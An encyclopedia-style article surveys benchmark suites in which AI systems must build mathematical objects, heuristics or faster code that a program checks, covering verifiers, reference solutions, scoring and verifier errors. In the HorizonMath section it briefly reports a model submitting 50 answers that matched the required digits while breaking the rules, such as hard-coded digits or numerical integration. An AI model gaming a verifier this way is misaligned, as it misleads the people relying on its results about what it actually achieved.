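# Benchmark suites of checkable construction and optimization tasks for AI

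## What these benchmarks contain and why they were built

Benchmark suites of checkable construction and optimization tasks are collections of problems for testing AI systems, chiefly large language models. Unlike in most other AI tests, the system has to construct something, such as a set of points, a program that plans delivery routes, or a faster version of existing code. A separate program, rather than a human, then checks whether the result obeys the rules and measures how good it is. For many of the tasks, nobody knows the best possible answer, so a system's score can keep rising after it has matched the best published results.

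These benchmarks need problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) calls this the generator-verifier gap and introduces HorizonMath, a suite of 113 mostly unsolved problems built around it. A benchmark with an answer key can only include questions that somebody has already solved, because checking a reply means comparing it with a stored answer.

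### The parts of a task

The no-three-in-line problem, which Henry Dudeney posed for a chessboard more than a century ago, has all the parts of a benchmark task. The goal is to choose as many points as possible from an n×n grid so that no three lie on a straight line of any slope. These rules are the task's statement. Fixing n, for example at 15, gives an instance, which is one concrete case that a system can attempt.

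The verifier is a program that accepts or rejects a submitted list of points. It confirms that the points are distinct and on the grid, then checks whether any three lie on one line. Points (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and (x₃, y₃) do so exactly when (x₂ − x₁)(y₃ − y₁) = (x₃ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁). A laptop can check all 4,060 triples in a list of 30 points in well under a second. Finding a good list by blind search is much harder, since there are about 10³⁷ ways to pick 30 points out of 225.

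If the list passes, the number of points in it is the objective value. That number means little without a reference. On the 15×15 grid, the natural reference is 30. Three points in one row break the rule, so the 15 rows can hold at most 30 points, and 30-point answers exist. The relative quality is the objective value divided by the reference. Where smaller is better, as with the length of a route, the fraction is inverted so that a higher figure still means a better answer.

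Ramanathan, Prellberg and colleagues, in *Four Methods, One Problem*, tried four methods on this puzzle. PatternBoost, which trains a neural network to imitate good configurations, placed 29 points on the 15×15 grid, for a relative quality of 29/30, or about 0.967. A reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and reward, solved the 10×10 grid perfectly but failed at 11×11 because its answers broke the no-three rule. Many suites are strict about invalid answers. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026), a suite of mathematical constructions, gives them zero however large they are. The most conventional of the four methods produced provably optimal answers up to 19×19, the largest grid on which any of them guaranteed an optimum. It gives every grid point a variable that is 1 or 0, requires the variables along each line to sum to at most 2, and solves the resulting problem with Gurobi, a commercial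 optimization solver. A good score from a language model on a task like this may still be worse than what an off-the-shelf solver achieves.

Reference solutions can also change as better ones are found. In February 2026, *Constraint Satisfaction Programming for the No-three-in-line Problem* (Prellberg, 2026) gave configurations with the full 2n points for every grid up to 60×60, which left 61 as the smallest open case. By 29 October, according to MathWorld's *No-Three-in-a-Line Problem*, mathematicians had 2n points for every n up to 78 except 75 and 77. In February, a benchmark author would have had no 130-point reference solution for a 65×65 grid, but one was available in June. For very large grids, the general constructions reach only about 1.5n points, and the standing conjecture is that nothing does better than about 1.81n. The reference for those grids has to be a best known solution,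 meaning the best one published so far, whether or not it is optimal. A system that beats it gets a relative quality above 1.

The remaining part is the budget, which limits the tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), money, evaluations or time a system may use on the task. Zhang allows a model without tools one response of at most 128,000 tokens per instance, and gives models with code and web access two hours on four processor threads. Suites also differ in what a system sees while it works. In *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a set of 47 engineering tasks, an agent submits a design, receives the verifier's output and revises, until it has used a fixed number of interactions. *FrontierOR* (2026) draws its 180 tasks from operations research, the mathematics of planning, routing and scheduling. The model cannot see the test data, the reference solution or the checker while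 it writes its program.

### Building an object, writing a heuristic, speeding up code

The grid puzzle is a construction task, one whose answer is the object itself. A problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, which appears in two benchmarks, shows how much this changes a question. In Omni-MATH, a benchmark with fixed answers, the correct reply is the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to write out a table of numbers that attains that value. A model can guess a formula from small cases, but it is much less likely to guess a whole table that satisfies every condition.

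Other tasks require a program that finds good answers to instances its author has not seen. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) takes such tasks from programming contests. In one, the program reads a long list of pickups and deliveries, chooses a prescribed number of them, and has two seconds to output a short route that serves the ones it chose. The score depends on how well the method works across many inputs, so a stored answer would not help.

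Problems of this sort are typically NP-hard. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different trips, and each additional city multiplies that number. Nobody has an algorithm that always finds the optimum for an NP-hard problem in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the instance, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Exact methods work on small instances. For larger ones, people use heuristics, which give up the guarantee of an optimal answer in return for a good one in reasonable time. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization*, add that no single algorithm performs best across all classes of problem, a consequence of the No Free Lunch theorem. Someone therefore has to choose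 and adapt a method for each new problem, and heuristic-writing tasks give that work to the AI.

Simulated annealing is a heuristic used very often in these contests. It builds on hill-climbing, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains with a graph example. The program starts from a random graph, adds or removes an edge, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. Hill-climbing stops at the first answer that no small change can improve, and that answer may be mediocre. Simulated annealing can escape such answers because it sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score. It does so with probability e^(−d/T), where d is the loss in score and T is a "temperature" that the program lowers as it runs, so that it accepts fewer losses over time. At T = 1 it accepts a one-point loss 37% of the time, and at T = 0.1 about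 once in 22,000 tries.

In code-speedup tasks, the goal is to make an already correct program faster. The verifier runs the old and new code on the same inputs, compares the outputs, and times both. The speedup is the old running time divided by the new one. *KernelBench* (2025) applies this to code for graphics processors, with reference programs in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, while AlgoTune covers general numerical routines. *InCoder-32B* (2026), a technical report on a coding model, reports that KernelBench has 250 tasks, ranging from single operations to whole neural networks. The reference program's output serves as a kind of answer key, but a submission must also run faster than the reference program to succeed.

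### Scaffolds and evolutionary code search

A language model on its own answers a prompt once. A scaffold is the software around the model that runs its code, returns scores and error messages, and lets it try again. Much of the work on checkable tasks uses a kind of scaffold called evolutionary code search. The user writes an evaluation function and supplies a starting program, which can be trivial. The software then repeatedly picks some of the better programs from a stored pool, puts them in a prompt, has the model write a variation, runs it, and adds it to the pool with its score.

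*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a system of this type. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which is related to the grid puzzle. The goal is to find as many vectors as possible with entries 0, 1 or 2 such that no three of them sum to zero modulo 3. The researchers fixed a simple skeleton that adds vectors one at a time in order of priority, skipping any that would break the rule, and let the model rewrite only the function that assigns the priorities. In eight dimensions, this led to a set of 512 vectors, larger than any known before. The same loop produced new heuristics for online bin packing, in which a program must assign each item to a container as it arrives.

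*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents the system of the same name as FunSearch's successor. The system evolves whole files of code, where FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, and needs thousands of model outputs, where FunSearch used millions. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method requires. For constructions, Georgiev and colleagues mostly had AlphaEvolve evolve search programs instead of the objects themselves. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, so one slow, computationally intensive call to the model leads to millions of trials that each take little computation.

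### From instance libraries to reusable suites

Since about 1990, operations researchers have compared algorithms on public libraries of test problems: TSPLIB for the travelling salesman problem, OR-Library for a mixture of problems, and MIPLIB for mixed-integer programs, in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. *FrontierOR* calls these libraries indispensable for testing algorithms but says they fall short for language models, because they supply many instances of established problem classes while doing little to widen the range of problems, and because they were not designed for language models. For example, a file of city coordinates is enough to test a travelling-salesman program, but it does not test whether a model can read an unfamiliar planning problem in plain English and work out what algorithm it needs.

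FunSearch and AlphaEvolve had the opposite weakness. Their problems were varied and their best results impressive, but outsiders could hardly tell how another system would have done under the same conditions. One obstacle was access to AlphaEvolve. When it appeared in May 2025, Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* reported that researchers outside the company could not yet use it. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), product managers at Google, announced a private preview for cloud customers that December, and general availability followed only in July 2026. In the meantime, other groups wrote open versions. The developers of *CodeEvolve* (2025) could run two open rivals, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, with matched settings and budgets. For AlphaEvolve they had to rely on published figures, which their system equalled or beat on 5 of 9 problems, and they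 could not match the budgets.

Human help is even harder to equalise. Google DeepMind (2025), the company behind both systems, wrote that most of its mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that steered it towards valid solutions. These accounts may both be true, for different problems. But when a person has tuned the scoring function for months, the result reflects that person's work as well as the AI system's. A suite fixes each problem's statement, verifier and reference in advance, so every system starts with the same setup.

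In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues moved partway toward standard measurement by running AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, reporting the failures along with the successes, and announcing a public repository of the problems with code. Wang and colleagues argue explicitly for standard measurement, citing FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the AI solutions to open problems that followed.

Not every suite traces back to these two systems. *KernelBench* came out in February 2025, and *CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) followed in April with 36 problems in combinatorial optimization (choosing the best among a vast but finite number of arrangements), both before AlphaEvolve was public. Imajuku and colleagues were responding to pass/fail coding tests on which models already rivalled strong human contestants, and Balunović and colleagues to mathematics questions that models could guess or memorise.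 Every suite has a statement, a verifier and a score, and the table shows how much these differ between suites.

| Suite | Year | Tasks | Submission | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KernelBench* | 2025 | 250 | Code for a graphics processor | Running time of the PyTorch version |
| MathConstruct, by Balunović and colleagues | 2025 | 121 | Mathematical object | None: the verifier passes or fails it |
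| CO-Bench, by Sun and colleagues | 2025 | 36 | Optimization algorithm | Established algorithms by human designers |
| ALE-Bench, by Imajuku and colleagues | 2025 | 40 | Heuristic program | Rankings of human contestants |
| *Frontier-Eng* | 2026 | 47 | Engineering design | Simulator score, subject to hard limits |
| HorizonMath, by Wang and colleagues | 2026 | 113 | Closed formula or mathematical object | Precise numerical value, best published result or list of required properties |
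| *FrontierOR* | 2026 | 180 | Optimization program | Gurobi's solution and running time |
| Endless Exam, by Zhang | 2026 | 69 instances in 14 families | Mathematical object or compact description of one | Best published construction (30 instances) or a computed baseline (39) |

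## Checking a proposed mathematical object by program

One task in MathConstruct, Balunović and colleagues' suite of competition problems, is to find a 10×10 matrix (a square table of numbers) with zeros on the main diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else and a rank of at most 3. A matrix has rank at most 3 when every row can be made by scaling and adding the same three lists of numbers. Filling the 90 free positions with random positive numbers will almost certainly give a rank of 10, so guessing won't work.

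One solution is to put (i − j)² in row i and column j, so that the first row reads 0, 1, 4, 9, …, 81. The entry is zero when i = j and positive otherwise. Since (i − j)² = i² − 2ij + j², every row is a combination of the same three lists (ten ones, the numbers from 1 to 10, and their squares), so the rank is at most three. Finding this matrix takes an idea, but a program can verify it without one by confirming the dimensions, checking the 100 entries, and computing the rank with a standard linear-algebra routine that allows a small tolerance for rounding.

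Balunović and colleagues define a construction problem as a triple (P, θ, V_θ). P is the statement in words, with symbols such as n in place of some numbers. θ holds the values of those symbols, here n = 10, and turns the statement into an instance. V_θ is the verifier, a function from the set O of possible objects to {0, 1}. For a matrix M it returns 1 exactly when

rank(M) ≤ 3, M_ii = 0 for every i, and M_ij > 0 whenever i ≠ j.

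Any object for which V_θ returns 1 is a solution. Doubling every entry of the matrix above gives another solution, and no answer key could list them all. The model, like a human contestant, sees the problem statement but not the verifier.

Passing the check proves that a 10×10 matrix of this kind exists, however the model found it. It does not prove that 3 is the lowest possible rank, which needs a separate argument. The top-left 3×3 block, with rows (0, a, b), (c, 0, d) and (e, f, 0), has determinant ade + bcf. This is positive because all six letters are positive, so the rank cannot be below 3. A model can submit a correct matrix without being able to give this argument or build such a matrix for any other n.

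### From 3,500 competition problems to 455 instances

The MathConstruct team read about 3,500 problems from the archives of 20 competitions and selected 158. They wanted problems in which finding the construction was most of the official solution, there were too many possible answers for a lucky guess, and the verifier was easy to write. They also preferred problems with parameters they could change. For each problem, one team member wrote a verifier and a program that produces valid answers, along with tests for both, and another reviewed the result. The team discarded 37 problems with faults they could not repair. The remaining 121 give 455 instances.

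Fifty-six of the 121 problems are Any-problems, for which any object that satisfies the conditions will do. The team adapted the others from different kinds of question. They include 18 All-problems, which originally called for every object of some kind, and 17 Inf-problems, which originally called for a proof that infinitely many objects exist. Since a model cannot submit an infinite list, it has to produce a set number of examples for an Inf-problem. In one task, it must find 32 pairs of positive integers x < y for which the cube root of 7x² − 13xy + 7y² equals |x − y| + 1. The pair (7, 13) works because the cube root of 343 is 7, and |7 − 13| + 1 is also 7. OpenAI's o1 derived all 32 pairs from the pattern that the differences y − x, such as 6, 12, 20 and 30, are products of consecutive whole numbers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking found a few correct pairs and then extrapolated from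 a pattern that does not hold. The verifier rejected its list because 27,274,396 is not a perfect cube.

The remaining 30 are Max-problems, in which the original task was to find the largest or smallest possible value of something. A full solution needs a proof that nothing can beat a certain value and an object that attains it, but MathConstruct requires only the object. The matrix task comes from a problem about the smallest possible rank, and the determinant argument above is part of the proof that MathConstruct drops. The number table from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad is another example. The contestant fills an n×n board with the numbers from 1 to n² and tries to minimise the number of "uphill paths", which start in a cell smaller than all its neighbours and move through adjacent cells with rising numbers. The statement of the 4×4 version gives the minimum, 25, and the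 model has to supply a board that attains it, but not the hard proof that no board has fewer paths.

### Variations and robust accuracy

Each problem file also contains a variation generator, which draws new parameter values. For the matrix, it picks a random n of at least 6. Very small values would make the task trivial. For example, every 2×2 matrix satisfies the rank condition, since none has a rank above 2.

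The variations allow two scores. Average accuracy is the share of a problem's variations that the model gets right, averaged over all problems. Robust accuracy counts a problem as solved only if the model gets every variation right. For example, one problem is about sequences that describe themselves, such as (1, 2, 1, 0), which contains one 0, two 1s, one 2 and no 3s. o1 recognised these from well-known examples and solved three of the four variations, so it scored 0.75 on this problem for average accuracy and 0 for robust accuracy. It failed on the fourth, a larger case for which the same construction works. Balunović and colleagues suspect it failed because the examples on the internet use only single digits.

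Robust accuracy is therefore a better sign that a model has a general method, but a model that knows the method still gets no credit for a problem if it miscopies one entry in one variation. Tested on 24 variations of each of ten problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got nearly all the trivial ones right and did worse as the answers grew longer, partly because long answers and large numbers leave more room for mistakes.

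OpenAI's o3-mini did best of the 14 models in the main 2025 evaluation, with 60.5% average accuracy and 41.3% robust accuracy. o1 had 44.9% and 24.8%, and GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, had 3.9% and 0.8%. By the end of September 2025, GPT-5 had reached an average accuracy of 82.0% at its high reasoning setting. Stanford University's AIMS Lab, which averages over individual instances instead of problems, reports 81.1%.

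### Could a program simply search for the answer?

If a short search program can find the object, the task no longer tests mathematical insight. Balunović and colleagues examined this in two ways, first by letting models run Python code up to four times per problem. Most models roughly doubled their accuracy, at about five times the cost, but the models tested were weak to begin with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 5% to 17%, and the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 20%.

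They also built brute-force agents. The first had to write a program that tries out candidates, and it could not change its approach after seeing the output. It solved 7.0% of the problems with GPT-4o and 9.9% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on inspection most of those successes involved either some real reasoning or luck. A second agent could brute-force small cases, look for a pattern and extend it to the full problem. It solved 18.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had already altered problems that trivial searches could solve, but they kept the ones that only the second agent solved because they considered spotting a pattern in small cases to be mathematical reasoning.

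That seems fair, since mathematicians work this way too. But the test only shows what two models from 2024 could brute-force with a minute or two of computing per attempt, and a better programmer might write a much cleverer search for the same problem.

### Verifiers also contain mistakes

In September 2025 the MathConstruct team announced that, after further checking, it had dropped five problems and corrected the verifiers of five more. So about 8% of the 126 problems in the original MathConstruct paper (Balunović et al.) had a serious fault, despite the tests and peer review.

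All 14 models scored higher on the corrected suite, which suggests that the faults had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong or made problems impossible to solve as written. o3-mini improved most, from 53.8% to 60.5% average accuracy. The number of problems it solved robustly rose from 44 of 126 to 50 of 121. Five repaired verifiers can explain at most five of those six extra problems, so something else must also have changed, perhaps because the model was run again. o1's robust count rose only from 29 to 30.

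A verifier can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. For example, the matrix verifier would reject every correct answer if it also applied its "positive entries" test to the diagonal. The authors' safeguards are good at catching this kind of error, because they ran known solutions through the verifiers and confirmed that a language model could pass each problem when given the solution. A missing condition that lets a verifier accept invalid objects is harder to find, and the authors concede that their tests could not cover every possible wrong answer.

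Benchmarks with stored answers are no less prone to error. FrontierMath is a set of very hard questions in which the model's code has to return the correct answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

### HorizonMath: checking answers that nobody has yet

All of MathConstruct's problems have known solutions. HorizonMath, by Wang and colleagues, has 113 problems, and only the ten used for calibration have known solutions. AI agents with web search compiled a long list of candidates from the research literature, and human experts cut it down. An earlier version, released in March 2026, had 101 problems in three classes that each need a different kind of check: 59 were about finding a formula, 33 about beating a published record, and 9 about finding an object that may or may not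 exist.

In the formula problems, a number is known to many decimal places but not as a closed form, meaning a finite expression built from standard constants and functions. One is an integral from particle physics mathematics, I₀ ≈ 1.77425, for which GPT-5.4 Pro found

I₀ = Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The verifier evaluates the formula and compares it with a precomputed reference value, normally to 20 digits. The prompt shows the model at most five significant figures, to discourage it from fitting an expression to the digits.

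Matching digits is not enough, because a program that computes the integral numerically also gets them right. So a second language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, reads each submission and rejects numerical integration, hard-coded digits, infinite sums and expressions with coefficients that look arbitrary. The last rule matters because a few long coefficients can fit any 20-digit number, whereas an expression with only small whole numbers is very unlikely to match one by accident. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, submitted 50 answers that had the right digits but broke the rules. The filter makes this part of the benchmark depend on a language model's judgement, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may sometimes let a loophole through or reject an unusual but valid formula.

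Record-beating problems do not require such judgement. In a version of the Kakeya problem, the model slides 128 thin triangles with fixed slopes up and down to make them overlap as much as possible. The verifier checks the submitted positions and computes the total area covered. AlphaEvolve's arrangement covered an area of 0.11481, and GPT-5.4 Pro's covers 0.10915, which is 4.9% less. In March, the *HorizonMath* project page had listed the improvement as 8.4% because it used an older construction as the reference.

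The other record that GPT-5.4 Pro broke concerns Ramsey numbers. R(k, k) is the smallest number of guests at a party that guarantees either k people who all know one another or k who are all strangers. Mathematicians try to prove that R(k, k) grows no faster than roughly cᵏ, for as small a c as possible. In 2024 Gupta, Ndiaye, Norin and Wei proved that any set of functions satisfying certain inequalities yields such a c, and reached 3.7992. GPT-5.4 Pro supplied functions that lower c to 3.6961, and the verifier confirmed the inequalities interval by interval. Checking this one finite object established a result about all large k, but only because people had already proved the theorem that connects the two.

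For existence problems, the verifier checks a list of required properties and returns pass or fail. One open question is whether three 10×10 Latin squares can be mutually orthogonal. In a 10×10 Latin square, each of ten symbols occurs once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 possible ordered pairs exactly once. A program can check three squares almost instantly. But if no mutually orthogonal triple exists, every submission will fail, and even a thousand failures would not prove that there is none.

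GPT-5.4 Pro solved eight of the 113 problems: five calibration problems and the three open problems described above. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its Max setting, solved 13: seven calibration problems, the same three open problems, and three more open problems that called for new formulas. (Wang and colleagues also call this model GPT-5.6 Sol Pro.) One of the new formulas is for the integral of the fifth power of the Airy function, which appears in optics and quantum mechanics, and the other two are for quality factors of spherical electromagnetic modes. Experts verified the solutions to all six open problems, none of which was an existence problem. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved three calibration problems and no open ones.

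Agreement to 20 digits does not prove a formula, and Wang and colleagues describe one that passes this check as a strong conjecture. They also prove the formula for I₀ by deriving it. Other formulas may be much harder to prove. The Ramanujan Machine project, which looks for formulas for mathematical constants, has published a list of them as a challenge for AI. Anyone can check these to as many digits as they like, but some had no known proof when the list came out.

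### Generated instances, and the answer "no"

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses generated problems instead of hand-picked ones. Its generator draws parameters for 39 types of combinatorial problem, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. A program called a solver then searches systematically for a solution to each instance or shows that there is none. The main set has 329 instances, and 30.7% of them have no solution. The model being tested must either submit a valid object or correctly answer that none exists.

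Judging whether a solution existed was much easier than constructing one. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about existence in 72.0% of cases, but only 18.5% of its answers were fully correct, less than it would have scored by always answering "no". With Python and general-purpose solvers, its score rose to 70.5%. GPT-5.5's rose from 66.9% to 80.9%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark includes only instances that at least one leading model had failed. Specialised software can solve the instances quickly. The reference solver's median time was 2.5 seconds, and the benchmark excludes any instance that took it more than an hour.

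The suite also provides an example of a verifier error. Pati and colleagues used a software library that recognises only one standard numbering of the points in each graph (a network of points and links). Its filter therefore rejected valid graphs whose points were numbered differently. The team noticed this and bypassed the filter.

When a model answers that no solution exists, there is no object to check, so the verifier only compares the answer with the solver's, and a correct answer may be a guess. The model would have to give a proof to show why no solution exists, and likewise to show that a construction is optimal or that a method works for every n. Programs can also check proofs written in a formal language, but this is a separate kind of test, and models now do very well on it. Four models had reached 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), which consists of such proofs, by 29 October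 2026.

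## Scoring a construction against the best one known

The goal of many construction tasks is to build the largest possible object of some kind, and a pass-or-fail score can't separate a good answer from a mediocre one. The Endless Exam, Zhang's suite of mathematical constructions, measures the object's size instead. In one task, a model has to build a graph with as many vertices as possible. No vertex may have more than four neighbours, and a path of at most five edges must connect any two vertices.

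Nobody knows how large such a graph can be. Any vertex has at most 4 others one link away, 12 two links away, then 36, 108 and 324, so no valid graph has more than 485 vertices. Zhang scores answers against the largest published graph, which has 364 vertices. GPT-6 Astra, working without tools, submitted a valid graph with 203 vertices, so its relative quality is 203/364, or about 0.558.

Relative quality is a/h(p) when larger values are better and h(p)/a when smaller values are better, where a is the submission's objective value and h(p) is the reference value at parameters p. For example, one task asks for a way to multiply two 5×5 matrices with as few multiplications of numbers as possible. The reference needs 93, so a method that needs 110 scores 93/110, or about 0.845. The score has no upper limit. On a task where the reference graph has 364 vertices, a valid graph with 400 would score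 400/364, or about 1.099.

Proven bounds would often make poor references, because they can be far above anything anyone has built. In one of the exam's number-colouring tasks, the bound is 8.1 times the best published construction, which would therefore score only 0.12 against it.

### Published records and generated baselines

The exam has fourteen families of problems, including cap sets, matrix multiplication and orthogonal Latin squares. Varying the parameters gives 69 instances, and as far as Zhang knows, the optimum is unknown for all of them. For 30 instances, the reference is a record from the mathematical literature. Zhang's programs generated the other 39 references, in most families by taking the better of a standard construction and the result of a ten-second computer search.

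Generated references can be weak. Zhang ran the same kind of program on the graph task and got 61 vertices. If 61 had been the reference, Astra's graph would have scored 3.33 despite having 161 fewer vertices than the record. A score above 1 against a generated reference therefore means the model beat a particular program, whose result mathematicians may have surpassed long ago. Zhang acknowledges that the literature has stronger constructions for some of the 39 instances.

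Ten of these instances are Heilbronn problems, in which the model places points in a square or triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three points is as large as possible. Running the reference search for ten minutes instead of ten seconds roughly doubled its result on the six instances Zhang tested. With code and web access, Astra averaged 2.14 on all ten, but much of that apparent gain may come from computing for longer than ten seconds.

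The models under test also contributed to some of the references. For four tasks about codes, Zhang's program used a library of smaller codes, one of which Astra had generated.

### Certificates for objects too large to list

Those four tasks concern trifference codes. In the smallest, the model looks for the largest possible set of strings of 64 symbols, each symbol being 0, 1 or 2. Any three strings in the set must have at least one position where one has 0, another has 1 and the third has 2. With tools, Astra found a set of 177,147 strings. Writing them out would take over 11 million digits, and testing every group of three would take about 9 × 10¹⁴ checks.

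Astra instead submitted a matrix with 11 rows and 64 columns. Each string is the sum, modulo 3, of the rows after each has been multiplied by 0, 1 or 2. The rows are independent, meaning that different choices of multipliers always give different strings, so the matrix produces 3¹¹ = 177,147 strings. A compact certificate is a short description, like this matrix, from which a program can confirm the validity and size of the full object.

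The verifier can avoid the huge number of checks because of how the strings arise:

1. Subtracting one string from all three in a group does not change the positions where they all differ, and the results are still in the set. The verifier can therefore assume that one of the three is all zeros. Call the others u and v.
2. At a given position, the three symbols all differ exactly when u + v is 0 there and u − v is not.
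3. For each possible sum z = u + v, the verifier keeps only the columns where z is 0 and computes the rank of what remains of the matrix. If the rank is 10, the only strings that are zero in all those columns are multiples of z. For three distinct strings, u − v is never a multiple of z, so it must be nonzero somewhere in those columns, as required. (If z is zero everywhere, any position where u is nonzero will do.)

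Since z and 2z have the same zeros, this leaves (3¹¹ − 1)/2 = 88,573 cases. Zhang's main verifier took under six seconds on a code three times as large.

The generated reference has 19,683 strings, so Astra's code scores 9. Claude Opus 5.5 submitted 531,441 strings and scored 27, the highest score that the exam's answer formats allow at this length. The scoring formula itself has no cap, and much larger codes may exist, since the proven upper bound is about 3.7 × 10¹¹ strings. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash submitted a valid code but scored zero because it wrote the rows as lists of numbers instead of strings of digits.

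Another kind of certificate describes a large code as a combination of smaller ones. In the Shannon-code tasks, the symbols sit on a circle and a receiver may confuse neighbours, so any two codewords must be at least two steps apart in some position. Joining every word of one valid code to every word of another produces a valid code with longer words, so the verifier only has to check the smaller codes and multiply their sizes. Qwen3.8-27B used this method to describe a code of 343⁴ × 10² words, about 1.38 trillion.

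The reference construction for that task has 367⁴ × 107 words. Astra and Opus 5.5 each scored 1.009 with tools. Zhang attributes the gain to replacing the 107-word part with a 108-word one. Mathematicians had already published the 108-word part, and a 2019 paper lists it in a table.

### No model beat a published record

Zhang tested nine models without tools, some at more than one level of reasoning effort, for a total of fourteen configurations. The overall score is 100 times the average relative quality over the 69 instances. It ranged from 7.55 for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to 91.90 for Astra at high effort. On the 30 instances with published records, average relative quality ranged from 0.07 to 0.76, and no configuration beat a record.

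More reasoning did not always help. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.90 at medium effort but only 43.73 at high effort, where it used up its 128,000 tokens on 32 of the 69 instances and scored zero on them. Those zeros are weak evidence of how good its constructions could have been with a larger budget.

Zhang also gave three models code and web access, all at high effort.

| Model | Overall score without tools | Overall score with tools | Published records matched (of 30) | Published records beaten | Generated references beaten (of 39) |
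|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.90 | 143.16 | 29 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.85 | 119.35 | 23 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.81 | 180.06 | 23 | 0 | 33 |

The only record Astra failed to match was for cap sets in 11 dimensions, where it scored 0.951. The prompts did not mention the reference values, but the models could look up published constructions on the web, so matching a record is a weaker achievement than it sounds. Beating one would have required a new construction.

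Zhang ran each configuration only once per instance. The confidence intervals come from resampling the instances, so they do not measure how much a model's answers vary between runs. In a separate experiment, Astra attempted the graph task again at the same effort and returned 192 vertices instead of 203. The evaluation covers only selected models and effort levels. A construction cannot score if it does not fit the answer formats or takes more than a minute to verify.

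### When the record moves

The goal in the exam's Schur tasks is to colour the whole numbers from 1 to N, for as large an N as possible, so that no two numbers of one colour add up to a third of the same colour. Adding a number to itself counts too. With two colours, the best possible N is 4, with 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue. The number 5 then fits neither colour, because 1 + 4 = 5 and 2 + 3 = 5. With eight colours, nobody knows the best possible N. Zhang uses the history of this problem to show how graded scores record successive improvements, and the last row of the table adds a later result.

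| Date of construction | N | How it follows from a smaller colouring | Score against 5,041 | Score against 5,362 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 5,041 | 3 × 1,680 + 1 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| 2021 | 5,286 | 33 × 160 + 6 | 1.049 | 0.986 |
| July 2026 | 5,362 | 10 × 536 + 2 | 1.064 | 1.000 |
| October 2026 | 5,372 | 10 × 537 + 2 | 1.066 | 1.002 |

The July construction comes from Bengone, Brouk and colleagues (2026), in *Shifted S-templates and improved lower bounds for Schur numbers*. They start with a six-colour solution and replace each number with a block of ten. Some places in the block get one of two new colours, and most of the others copy the colour of the original number. Earlier templates allowed only these two options, and could multiply N by at most 9 when adding two colours. Bengone and colleagues also let a place copy the colour of a neighbouring number, which raised the multiplier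 to 10. The idea came up in a conversation with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, although another mathematician, Romain Ageron, had independently developed a very similar one.

The eight-colour record builds on the six-colour one, so even a small improvement to the six-colour record raises both. *A new lower bound for the sixth Schur number* (Chen, Zhu and Long, 2026) raised the six-colour record from 536 to 537 on 22 October 2026, its first improvement since 2000. The July rule then raised the eight-colour record by ten. The exam's six-colour and eight-colour instances use references of 536 and 5,362, so both references were out of date a month after Zhang's last model runs.

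In November, *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (2026) raised the record size for cap sets from 1,082 to 1,104 points in 9 dimensions and from 5,504 to 5,744 in 11. Both cases are also exam instances, so at least four of the 30 published references are obsolete.

Zhang keeps every reference fixed within a version of the benchmark, currently bench-v1.0. This keeps scores from different months comparable, but a score above 1 no longer proves a new record. A model that copied the new 11-dimensional cap set from the web would score 1.044 without having discovered anything. Updating the reference in a new version would fix this but would also change old scores. For example, an answer that had matched the eight-colour record would fall from 1 to 0.998. Converting an old score only requires multiplying it by the old reference and dividing by the new one, provided that people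 state which version they used.

Other fields are moving at least as fast. In June 2026, *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) reported better methods for 207 of the 680 matrix-multiplication sizes it considered. Kissing numbers, which count how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, are another example. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, used an AI research system to improve the records in nineteen dimensions between 25 and 55. Two months later came *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026), for which an AI agent wrote and ran the search. (The exam uses dimensions 13 to 15, so its kissing references survived.)

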